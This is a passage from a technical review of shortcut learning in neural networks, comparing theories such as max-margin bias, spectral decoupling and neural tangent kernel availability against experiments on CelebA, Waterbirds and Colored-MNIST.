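Pezeshki and colleagues report that they used the test data to choose the settings for this task, as was customary for all the methods they compared. They chose to switch the penalty on after 450 training steps. The resulting network's training accuracy was only 70.0%, whereas a simple rule based on colour alone reaches about 85%. Without the test data, there would be little reason to prefer the network.

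On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This experiment used a modified penalty, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(f-\gamma)^2$, with separate values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each class, and all four values were tuned to maximize worst-group accuracy. The tuned $\gamma$ was 0.44 for the common class, dark hair, and 2.5 for the rare class, blond hair. Unequal values of $\gamma$ can shift the decision threshold towards the rare class. Since the worst group is blond men, some of the improvement may come from that shift rather than from decoupling.

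### Why large margins can favour the shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain the same failures by where training ends. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly and there is no ridge, no finite weights minimize cross-entropy. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Late in training the pull is close to $e^{-m}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. The direction of the weights then converges to the max-margin solution, the one that solves

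$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

A linearized network follows the same rule, with the change in its weights in place of $w$. A real network can follow it only for a limited time, because its weights grow without limit and eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

For the two-feature example, the constraints are $a+b\ge1$ and $b-a\ge1$. The cheapest solution is $a=0$, $b=1$, in agreement with the slow disappearance of the shortcut found above. Puli and colleagues add noise, and with it the answer changes. Their inputs are

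$$x=(Bz,\;y,\;\xi_1,\dots,\xi_{d-2}),$$

where the shortcut $z$ agrees with the label $y$ in 90% of cases and the $\xi$'s are independent standard Gaussian variables. The core input is the label itself, so a perfect solution exists.

A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with $B=10$ and $d=300$ classified all of them correctly. But its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data in which $z$ agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the features agreed and about 30% of those where they conflicted. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so unfinished optimization does not explain the failure.

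The reason is that the max-margin rule counts the size of the weights, and the shortcut is cheap. Using only the core feature requires a weight of one, at a cost of 1. Using the shortcut for the agreeing examples requires a weight of about $1/B$, at a cost of $1/B^2$. That leaves $k$ conflicting training examples with margins of about $-1$. Each has its own noise vector of squared length close to $d$, so the model can raise that example's margin by 2 at a cost of about $4/d$. The total is roughly

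$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B=10$, 3,000 noise directions and 10 conflicting examples, this is well below 0.1. As with the noisy inputs under squared error, the correction barely affects any other example, old or new.

Puli and colleagues turned this into a theorem. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, if

$$n>N_0,\qquad k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\ln(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

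then with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$ the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Its accuracy on new conflicting examples is then at most 50%. Since $d$ may still be smaller than $n$, the result does not require more weights than examples.

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than the experiment suggests they need to be. The constant $C_1$ in the proof is above 100,000, while the experiment had about three input dimensions per conflicting example. The theorem proves that max-margin training can favor an inferior feature, and the experiment shows the same effect far outside the range the proof covers.

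Ridge regularization did not solve the problem. In an 800-dimensional version, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it because they favour the shortcut, as they do under squared error.

The starvation theorem does not cover this task, because it assumes that $U$ is close to the identity, which requires the gradients of different training examples to be nearly orthogonal. In a linear model the gradient is the input itself, and two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of $B^2+1=101$ plus noise. Puli and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling still reaches 100% test accuracy on this task, so the theorem cannot explain why it works.

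The two accounts are closer than this suggests, because both depend on $h(m)$ shrinking as the model fits an example. Once the model uses the shortcut to classify the agreeing examples confidently, those examples stop contributing to learning the core feature. The conflicting examples could still contribute, but the noise lets the model fit them individually, and then their influence shrinks too. In the noise-free example, the model couldn't fit them individually, and it eventually learned the core feature.

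### Controlling the margins

A model that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues proved a converse for their task. If $d<n$ and a linear model gives all training examples the same positive margin, then with probability one the model puts zero weight on the shortcut and on the noise. A common margin of one is equivalent to zero squared error, so on these data squared error removes the shortcut, while cross-entropy keeps it.

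They therefore proposed losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it, which they call margin control. One version mirrors the cross-entropy loss at the threshold, another damps the output before the loss is computed, a third adds a penalty of $\ln(1+f^2)$, and the fourth is spectral decoupling.

They then compared the four losses with ordinary cross-entropy on real images, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. This comparison also retested spectral decoupling against a better-tuned baseline. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. For the columns marked "groups", they chose the settings using group labels in the validation data. For the other columns, they used only class labels.

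| Loss | CelebA, groups | CelebA, classes only | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 77.9 |
| Damped output | 79.4 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 |
| Mirrored loss | 81.1 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 |

Spectral decoupling reached 81.4% on CelebA, close to the original 83.24%. But its advantage over ordinary cross-entropy shrank from 43 percentage points to 9, because tuning the learning rate and weight decay raised the cross-entropy baseline to 72.8%. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate combined with strong weight decay keeps margins from growing, as margin control does. Each figure averages only two runs, and the two cross-entropy runs on CelebA differed widely. All four alternatives again had separate settings for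 each class.

Gains on these two datasets also may not carry over to others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on another shortcut benchmark, NICO++.

### When the core feature varies

Lim and colleagues argue that large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning, because shortcuts can survive when a penalty keeps the margins small. They state in Corollary 3.3 that, as the penalty $\beta$ in spectral decoupling goes to infinity, the ratios between a linear model's weights approach those of the squared-error solution.

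A strong penalty forces all outputs close to zero, where the cross-entropy loss is nearly a straight line, $\ln2-\tfrac12yf$. Up to a constant, the penalized loss is then

$$-\tfrac12yf+\tfrac{\beta}{2}f^2=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big(f-\frac{y}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

which is squared error with shrunken labels. The decision boundary is therefore the same as for squared error. If squared error favours the shortcut on the data in question, so does strong spectral decoupling. In their experiment with four clusters of points and a two-layer ReLU network, the boundary under cross-entropy moved to the squared-error one as $\beta$ rose to 1.

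This result seems to contradict the uniform-margin theorem because the two assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core input equals the label exactly, so a linear model can reach zero squared error with the core feature alone. Lim and colleagues use Gaussian clusters with variance in every direction, so no linear function reproduces the labels exactly. They attribute the shortcut's lasting influence to that variance.

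Adding variance to the core input of the two-feature example tests this explanation. Replace $y$ with $u=y+\nu$, where $\nu$ is Gaussian noise with variance $v$, and keep the 90% shortcut. With unlimited data and no ridge, the squared-error solution is

$$f=\frac{0.8\,v}{0.36+v}\,z+\frac{0.36}{0.36+v}\,u.$$

The shortcut's weight is zero at $v=0$, as Puli and colleagues' theorem requires, and exceeds the core input's weight above $v=0.45$, as Lim and colleagues' argument allows. The two results are therefore consistent, and which one applies depends on the variance of the core input.

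Cross-entropy without a penalty behaves differently on the same data. Its minimum is the logarithm of the odds that the label is $+1$,

$$f=(\ln9)\,z+\frac{2}{v}\,u,$$

so the shortcut has the larger weight only above $v\approx0.91$. At $v=0.5$, the core feature alone is right 92% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Cross-entropy then classifies 74% of the conflicting examples correctly, and squared error only 44%. A strong output penalty would move the model from the better solution towards the worse one.

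Cross-entropy therefore keeps more of the shortcut than squared error when the core feature is exact and the model can use noise to fit the conflicting examples individually. Squared error can keep more when the core feature varies and there are too many examples for the model to do this.

Real datasets may not fit either case exactly. Puli and colleagues treat hair colour in CelebA as a perfect core feature, but when they inspected misclassified images, they found blond people labelled as not blond. Even a network trained on equal numbers from every group, with no shortcut to exploit, was only 89% accurate on its worst group.

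Lim and colleagues' test on real images is inconclusive. They trained a pretrained ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling at $\beta=0.1$. Under all three, test accuracy was about 82% on Waterbirds and 95.1% on CelebA. The predictions matched the shortcut labels slightly more often than the true labels, at about 83% and 95.3%. These differences are small, and they constructed the shortcut labels using the network's test predictions, which favours a match. They also used one fixed penalty for both classes, so the lack of improvement does not contradict the gains that Puli and colleagues obtained with tuned, class-specific settings.

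## When does kernel theory predict that a shortcut will beat the core feature?

A shortcut can beat the core feature just by predicting the training labels better, as colour does in the original Colored-MNIST. To see what else matters, one has to vary a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), then used the NTK to explain their results.

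### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Given the label $y=\pm1$, both are Gaussian with variance one and means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. The shortcut's predictivity is the probability that the sign of $z_s$ matches the label. It equals $\Phi(\mu_s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The core feature's predictivity is likewise $\Phi(\mu_c)$. Predictivity is 90% when $\mu$ is 1.28 and 85% when $\mu$ is 1.04.

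The network receives the input

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more reliable, so the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ measures its relative availability.

Even the best classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, because both values carry information about the label. In the main experiments, $z_s$ and $z_c$ had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 85% for the shortcut and 90% for the core feature, the best linear rule gives $z_s$ about 0.41 times the weight of $z_c$. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only the excess. They record the network's decisions $\hat y=\pm1$ on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and compute

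$$\text{reliance}=\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|.$$

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. The optimal classifier comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two Gaussian classes. One network shown in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. If the two features were equally predictive, a linear classifier with that bias would weight the shortcut slightly more than twice as heavily as the core feature.

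### Depth, activation and pixel area

Their default network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples with squared error. Averaged over ten runs, these networks preferred the more available feature when both features had a predictivity of 90%. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive.

The bias grew with depth in an experiment where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature but had a predictivity of only 85%. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function in networks of depth 2 and width 128, where both features had a predictivity of 90% and the size ratio was 32. ReLU and tanh networks showed a larger bias than linear ones, which were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

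Part of the bias may come from unfinished training. With a size ratio of 32, a linear kernel's slow mode has an eigenvalue about 3,700 times smaller than its fast mode. After the 5,000 training steps used, a linear model with a fixed kernel would leave about 7% of the slow mode unlearned even at the highest stable learning rate, and about three quarters at a tenth of that rate. But the linear networks showed less bias after training for just as long, so slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

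In the test of pixel area, a ResNet-18 classified images that contained a circle and a square. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut value, and the square's colour encoded the core value. The circle's area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels. When the two features were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its area relative to the square's. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even when it was less predictive.

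Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99%, and varied the background's predictivity. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflict fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey raised that accuracy. Changing the background also affected how much the model relied on it when they froze a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only its output layer. This last case is closest to the theory because its kernel stays constant during training.

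### What the kernel theorems establish

The theory concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. For linear units, the kernel is the inner product $x\cdot x'$. For ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues use

$$K(x,x')=\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(u),\qquad h(u)=\frac1\pi\Big(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big),$$

where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. This is the kernel of a network that trains only its output layer; training both layers would double the first term in $h$.

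They approximate $h(u)$ by the quadratic $\tfrac{815}{3072}(1+u)^2$ and take the limit where the variance within each class goes to zero. The data then consist of two points, $m$ and $-m$, where $m=(m_s,m_c)=(\alpha_s\mu_s,\alpha_c\mu_c)$. On two points a kernel has at most two modes. The linear kernel's only mode with a positive eigenvalue is proportional to $m\cdot x$. The ReLU kernel has this mode and a second one that takes the same value at $m$ and $-m$.

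The two ReLU modes have equal eigenvalues, so spectral bias predicts no order between them. The predictor $f$ in the theorems includes the label's full projection on every mode, as at the end of training, so the theorems do not use eigenvalues as learning speeds. Hermann and colleagues multiply one component of $m$ by a factor $b$, keep the modes fixed, and recompute the projections to get a second function. They define the alignment $\gamma$ as the normalized inner product of the two functions over the data, and measure sensitivity to a feature by the derivatives of $\gamma$ with respect to that feature's $b$ at $b=1$.

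In the linear case both functions are multiples of the same mode, so $\gamma$ stays at one and every derivative is zero. Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability. For the ReLU kernel, the sensitivities $\zeta_s$ and $\zeta_c$ have equal size for the first eight derivatives and first differ at the ninth:

$$|\zeta_s|-|\zeta_c|=\frac{5670\,(m_sm_c)^8\,(m_s^2-m_c^2)}{\|m\|^{18}}.$$

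By this measure, the shortcut beats the core feature when $\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c$. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the shortcut has to be more than 1.24 times as large as the core feature.

The ninth derivative appears because $\gamma$ depends only on the angle $\theta$ by which the rescaling rotates $m$, and for small angles $\gamma\approx1-\theta^8/512$. Enlarging either feature by the same small percentage rotates $m$ by the same angle to first order, so the effects on $\gamma$ first differ at ninth order. If $m=(2,1)$, enlarging the larger component by 10% rotates $m$ by 2.12°, and enlarging the smaller one by 10% rotates it by 2.25°. In both cases the alignment falls by about one part in 100 trillion.

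Which feature changes the alignment more also depends on whether we enlarge or shrink the features. In this example, enlarging the smaller feature changes the alignment more than enlarging the larger one, which would suggest that the network is more sensitive to the smaller feature. If we shrink the features by 10% instead, the order reverses, with angles of 2.49° for the larger feature and 2.34° for the smaller.

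The result also depends on coding the labels as 0 and 1. With labels of $\pm1$, the labels have no projection on the mode that takes equal values at $m$ and $-m$. The ReLU and linear networks then have the same linear predictor, $f(x)=m\cdot x/\|m\|^2$, and all sensitivities are zero for both. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation for the experimental difference between ReLU and linear networks.

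The rule has a simpler justification. On an input where the features conflict, $x=(m_s,-m_c)$, the linear function outputs $(m_s^2-m_c^2)/\|m\|^2$, so the classification follows the shortcut whenever $m_s>m_c$. The same holds for the linear network. The alignment $\gamma$ does not reflect this dependence on the shortcut because it compares functions only at the two training points, where the features agree.

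Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by training kernel models on 50 examples, with both the quadratic and the exact ReLU kernel, and found the same pattern of biases. This supports the quadratic approximation. However, the standard deviation within each class was only 0.01, with at least one class mean component equal to 1, whereas the classes in their network experiments overlapped.

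### Clusters of unequal size

Lim and colleagues also analyse a linear kernel but keep the variance. Their inputs form Gaussian clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has centre $\mu_k$ (now a vector) and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. A shortcut creates large clusters where it agrees with the label and small clusters where it conflicts with the label.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the eigenvalues as

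$$\lambda_i=\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2+a_i,$$

where the $a_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix $\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top$. If the centres are orthogonal, each has its own mode with $a_k=\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2$, so larger clusters have larger eigenvalues and the model learns them first. Proposition 3.2 describes the linear model that minimizes squared error with unlimited data. For orthogonal centres, its output at the centre of cluster $k$ is the correct label multiplied by

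$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}{\sum_j\pi_j\sigma_j^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

Suppose each class has one large cluster with 45% of the data and one small cluster with 5%. All four centres are orthogonal and lie at distance 2 from the origin, and the variance is one. The table compares these clusters with four clusters of equal size.

| Share of the data | Eigenvalue | Output at the centre, times the label | Accuracy within the cluster |
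|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.8 | 0.64 | 91% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.17 | 64% |
| 25% (all clusters equal) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 84% |

The centres of the small clusters are still on the correct side of the boundary, but so close to it that the noise causes many errors.

The large clusters have both a larger eigenvalue and a larger final output, but the eigenvalue does not cause the output. Proposition 3.2 describes the best linear function, which full training reaches regardless of the order in which features are learned. Stretching the inputs, including their noise, along one direction would change the eigenvalues but not the final predictions.

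Lim and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue can rise while the final weight falls. Moving the centre of a large cluster from distance 2 to distance 4 raises its eigenvalue from 2.8 to 8.2 but lowers the model's weight along that direction from 0.32 to 0.22. The output at the centre still rises, from 0.64 to 0.88, because the input there is twice as large. Part of the divergence therefore comes from measuring influence by the weight alone.

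### Why the results for linear models differ

If the variance in this example shrinks to zero, the output at every centre reaches one, whatever the clusters' shares. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters. Its decision boundary tilted towards the heavier clusters when the variance was large, but did not depend on the cluster weights when the variance was very small.

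This limit explains much of the disagreement. Hermann and colleagues take the variance to zero, so a linear model can reproduce the labels exactly at the training points, and rescaling a feature has no effect there. With nonzero variance, the model must make larger errors somewhere, and minimizing squared error puts them on the small clusters.

The definitions of bias also differ, because Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance of a linear discriminant in their experiments, while Lim and colleagues don't subtract a baseline. With balanced classes, the linear discriminant has the same decision boundary as the squared-error solution in Proposition 3.2, so a fully trained linear model would have zero shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' definition, even though it favours the large clusters.

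### A condition for the shortcut to win

Orthogonal centres give every cluster its own direction, so no single direction represents the shortcut in all of them. To compare a shortcut with a core feature directly, let the input be $(m_s s,\;m_c y)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Here $s=\pm1$ is the shortcut, and $r$ is the average of $sy$. Let $\tau$ be a ridge term on the covariance, which can also stand for the effect of limited data. Solving for the weights shows that a linear model trained on squared error misclassifies most conflicting examples when

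$$\frac{m_c^2}{m_s^2}+\frac{(1-r^2)\,m_c^2}{\sigma^2+\tau}<r.$$

A larger shortcut, a stronger correlation, more noise and stronger regularization all make this condition easier to satisfy. For the two-feature example from the earlier sections, with $m_s=3$, $m_c=1$, $r=0.8$ and no noise, it gives $\tau>0.52$, as before. When $r$ is close to one and $\sigma^2+\tau$ is large, the condition becomes $m_s>m_c$, the rule that Hermann and colleagues derived.

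With noise but no ridge, the shortcut can win only if the core feature is noisy enough. If the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, accuracy from the core input alone must be at most 93%. If it agrees 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, the limit is 98.5%.

A less predictive shortcut can therefore win even with unlimited data and complete training, but only within these limits. This happens because squared error rewards outputs close to $\pm1$. Unlike a core input that varies from one example to the next, a large shortcut that takes two values can produce such outputs on most examples.

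### Core features that require a nonlinear function

So far both features have been linear. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) compares one linear feature with many nonlinear ones. The first coordinate of each input is $\gamma y$, which separates the classes linearly. Each of the other $d-1$ coordinates is zero for negative examples and either $+1$ or $-1$ for positive ones. The absolute value of any one of these other coordinates therefore also predicts the label perfectly, but no linear function of them does.

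Their Theorem 4.2 covers the max-margin solution for the full NTK of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. Cross-entropy training approaches this solution in the kernel regime. If $d$ is large enough and $\gamma$ is at least 7 but below a small multiple of $\sqrt d$, the predicted label depends only on the first coordinate. For instance, the classifier labels $(\gamma,0,\dots,0)$ positive and $(-\gamma,1,\dots,1)$ negative, although all the other coordinates indicate the opposite class in each case.

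The linear feature wins even though the nonlinear coordinates make up most of a positive example's squared length. If the classes are balanced, the linear coordinate has about a hundred times the variance of any other single coordinate. It also has the lowest degree. Both properties raise a feature's eigenvalue, and the theorem does not separate their effects. Since every feature predicts the label perfectly, the theorem also doesn't show how much less predictive the linear feature could be and still win.

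Morwani and colleagues looked for a similar effect on Waterbirds by training a small network, initialized for the lazy regime, on the 2,048 outputs of a frozen ResNet-50. They found six directions that almost fully determined its predictions. Accuracy was 90.5% on the original inputs and 89.7% after they replaced everything outside those directions with values from other images. The network therefore used few directions, but they could represent the bird, the background or both.

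### Principal components and noise

Features in images rarely correspond to individual coordinates. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) relates the kernel's leading modes to the leading principal directions of the data. If colour accounts for the direction of greatest variance, a network should learn it early. In the paper's Colored-MNIST experiment, the network learned colour first, and the digit became dominant later.

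Their Theorem 7 bounds the angle between the leading eigenvectors of the NTK matrix and those of the matrix of inner products between inputs. The NTK is that of a two-layer ReLU network, again with a quadratic approximation. For $N$ unit-length inputs, the theorem states that the sine of the angle is at most

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)\rho^2}{\delta},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs and $\delta$ is the gap between the last included eigenvalue and the next.

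The bound fails for two inputs with an inner product of $-0.3$. The leading eigenvector of the inner-product matrix gives them opposite signs, while the leading mode of the kernel gives them the same sign. The sine of the angle between them is therefore 1, but the bound allows at most 0.87. The bound omits the kernel's constant term, which can make a nearly constant mode the leading one. The broader claim that high-variance directions have large eigenvalues does not depend on this theorem, since Karkada and colleagues' formula also implies it.

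Li and colleagues also use a standard result about noisy matrices to explain why noise can favour a shortcut. Suppose a feature contributes a component of strength $\beta$ to the inner-product matrix, and random noise of strength $\sigma$ is added to the entries. If $\beta\le\sigma$, the corresponding eigenvector retains almost nothing of the feature. If $\beta>\sigma$, the eigenvector's squared overlap with the feature is $1-\sigma^2/\beta^2$. With $\beta=3$ for the shortcut and 1.2 for the core feature, noise of strength 1 gives squared overlaps of 0.89 and 0.31. Increasing the noise to 1.2 reduces them to 0.84 and zero.

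This agrees with their finding that Gaussian noise in the images increased the shortcut bias on Colored-MNIST, even though the noise carried no information about the label. The agreement is only qualitative, because pixel noise does not act as independent Gaussian noise on the inner products.

The rest of their analysis does not use a fixed kernel. Li and colleagues assume that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, and they treat the training examples as players that reinforce one or the other. Under these assumptions, full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and mini-batch training favours the core feature. Smaller batches did reduce the shortcut bias in their experiment, but a full account would have to explain the separation into subnetworks rather than assume it.

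### Measuring availability in a trained network

Applying any of these results to photographs requires a measure of availability that works without known values of $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$. Lim and colleagues compute their availability sum from the empirical NTK. If $g$ lists the $\pm1$ labels that a feature assigns to a sample of images, the sum is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\left(\frac{v_i\cdot g}{\|g\|}\right)^2,$$

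where $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $K$ and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and CelebA and a two-layer ReLU network for the MNIST variants. The table shows the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, with the spread over five runs.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Spectral decoupling |
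|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.022 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |

The shortcut label had the higher average availability in every case. The evidence is clearest for Colored-MNIST, where the shortcut label is the colour. The network's predictions matched colour better than the true label only early in training. Its final test accuracy was about 92%, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST, so it still relied partly on the shortcut.

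The results for photographs are harder to interpret because the hand-made shortcut labels depend on the network's own test predictions. Lim and colleagues gave each combination of label and shortcut value the class that the network predicted most often for it. On Waterbirds, the network recognized only 47% of waterbirds in front of land, so they were all given the landbird shortcut label. The shortcut label matches the true label for all other birds, so the two differ on only about six images in a sample of 500 training images. For CelebA, the two labels differ only for blond men, and a sample of the same size contains four or five of them.

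All these changes also move labels towards the more common class. This makes the shortcut label closer to a constant function, which is often the kernel's top mode, so its higher availability may partly reflect the class imbalance. Another experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which they shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, supports this reading. The label given by the background alone had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's final predictions matched the background label more closely than the true label. Lim and colleagues found that the network had first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, and they acknowledge that the measure can fail to detect a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

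In a controlled test on Patched-MNIST, the patch's measured availability rose as its size increased from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, in line with the pixel-area experiment. In a second controlled test, measured availability also rose when the shortcut's correlation with the label increased. This measure therefore mixes availability with predictivity, unlike the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$. Hermann and colleagues make the same objection to the notion of feature strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory of gradient starvation.

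The measure did track a reversal caused by pretraining. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish cats from dogs in a dataset where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. In a network trained from scratch, the shortcut label was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the predictions depended more on the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout, and the predictions depended more on the animal. Whether a dataset favours the shortcut or the core feature can therefore depend on the network's initial weights.

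## Do finite-width networks learn features in the order the kernel predicts?

The kernel at initialization predicts the order in which a network learns functions, how much longer one takes than another, and which function the network computes after training. These predictions can fail separately. A network could learn colour before shape, as the kernel predicts, but take only ten times as long to learn shape instead of the predicted hundred. It could also learn a different classifier from the one kernel regression would give.

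### Training on one function at a time

Karkada and colleagues tested the order and timing of learning in networks whose features changed during training. They trained each three-layer ReLU network, with 8,192 units per hidden layer, on a single Hermite polynomial from those that their formula ranks by variance and degree. They recorded how long each network trained before its mean squared error fell to 0.1. The inputs were either CIFAR-5m images or 200-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose variance differed across dimensions. Every step used new examples, so a shortage of data could not affect the results.

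In a smaller version with ten input dimensions, Karkada and colleagues found that the first layer's weights grew mainly along the directions that the target depended on, whereas in the kernel regime they would hardly have changed. The networks still learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, whereas a fixed kernel gives $\lambda^{-1}$.

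They also moved the networks between regimes by rescaling the output and adjusting the learning rate to match. The table shows how this changes the effect of a hundredfold gap between two eigenvalues.

| Regime | Training time proportional to | Ratio of training times for a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime | $\lambda^{-1}$ | 100 |
| Feature learning, standard scaling | $\lambda^{-1/2}$ | 10 |
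| Feature learning, output scaled down strongly | about $\lambda^{-0.4}$ | about 6 |

A training run much too short for a kernel model to learn a slow function may therefore be long enough for a real network. In the two-feature example, the slow mode takes 29 times as long to learn as the fast one. With an exponent of one half, it would take only about 5.4 times as long, if the rule also holds for a target with both modes.

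The exponent of one half did not change when Karkada and colleagues varied the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and input variances, though they ran each variation only once. They suspect that the exponent of 0.4 depends on such settings.

Each network was trained on only one polynomial, so the experiment doesn't test how learning one function affects learning another. With a fixed kernel and squared error this would not matter, because the modes evolve independently. But when the kernel changes during training, learning one function can speed up or slow down another. The polynomials are also uncorrelated on Gaussian inputs, whereas a shortcut and a core feature are correlated. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order for separate tasks, but it doesn't show how a network divides its learning between a bird and the background in the same photograph.

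When Cao and colleagues trained a network on a sum of polynomials, it learned the low degrees first. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a fully connected network and a transformer, trained on functions of binary inputs, both learned the products of the fewest inputs first. For inputs on the circle, Kalvankar found that changes in a narrow network's kernel during training strengthened its lowest frequencies, which reinforced the kernel's original preference for them.

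### Ranking tasks on real images

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) computed the modes of a network's NTK at initialization on CIFAR-10 images, then created tasks by relabelling every image with the sign of one mode. They trained both the network and its linear approximation on each task, using a logistic loss. The architectures included the small convolutional network LeNet and the larger ResNet-18.

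Both kinds of model were less accurate on new images for modes with smaller eigenvalues. ResNet-18 also needed more steps to fit these modes, and its weights moved further from their initial values in doing so. The kernel's ranking therefore held for both training time and accuracy. But the linearized models were much more accurate than the real networks on these tasks.

A second set of tasks reversed that advantage. Here the label was the sign of a linear function $u\cdot x$, and the direction $u$ varied from task to task. To predict which directions are easy, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculated how strongly the kernel favours each one. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in all directions, the answer is

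$$\alpha(u)=\left\|\,\mathbb E_x\!\left[\nabla^2_{x,\theta}f(x;\theta_0)\right]u\,\right\|^2.$$

The matrix in brackets describes how the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves. Multiplying it by $u$ gives the change when the input moves along $u$. Apart from normalization, $\alpha$ is the same as Lim and colleagues' availability, and for a single mode it equals the eigenvalue.

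A rotation-invariant kernel gives every direction the same $\alpha$ on such inputs. The kernels of convolutional networks strongly favoured some directions over others, and trained networks were more accurate on the directions with larger $\alpha$. This time the networks were much more accurate than their linearizations. The ranking by $\alpha$ held in both sets of tasks, but it did not predict whether the networks or their linearizations would perform better.

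### Easy and hard examples in the same training run

For shortcuts, a more relevant comparison is between examples that a single network learns together. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared ordinary and nearly linear training from the same initial weights. They replaced the network's output with

$$f^\alpha(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\alpha\,\big(f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big)$$

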